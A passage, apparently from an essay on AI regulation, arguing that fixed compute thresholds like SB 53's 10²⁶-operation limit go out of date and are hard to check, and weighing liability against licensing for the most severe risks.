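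Fixed limits also go out of date. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but as training becomes more efficient, models below that limit will become more capable. Regulators can revise the number, but they will need the same scarce experts to do it. The limit can also be hard to check. LawAI notes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above it.

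These are good reasons not to license every model or write every safety rule as a number. But liability is a weak substitute for licensing when the risks are most severe, because it applies only after the harm and a company can't pay out more than it has. A regulator could also combine licensing with persuasion. It could require approval for the few activities where even one failure would be unacceptable, such as giving a highly capable hacking model access to the internet, and begin with a conversation about nearly everything else.
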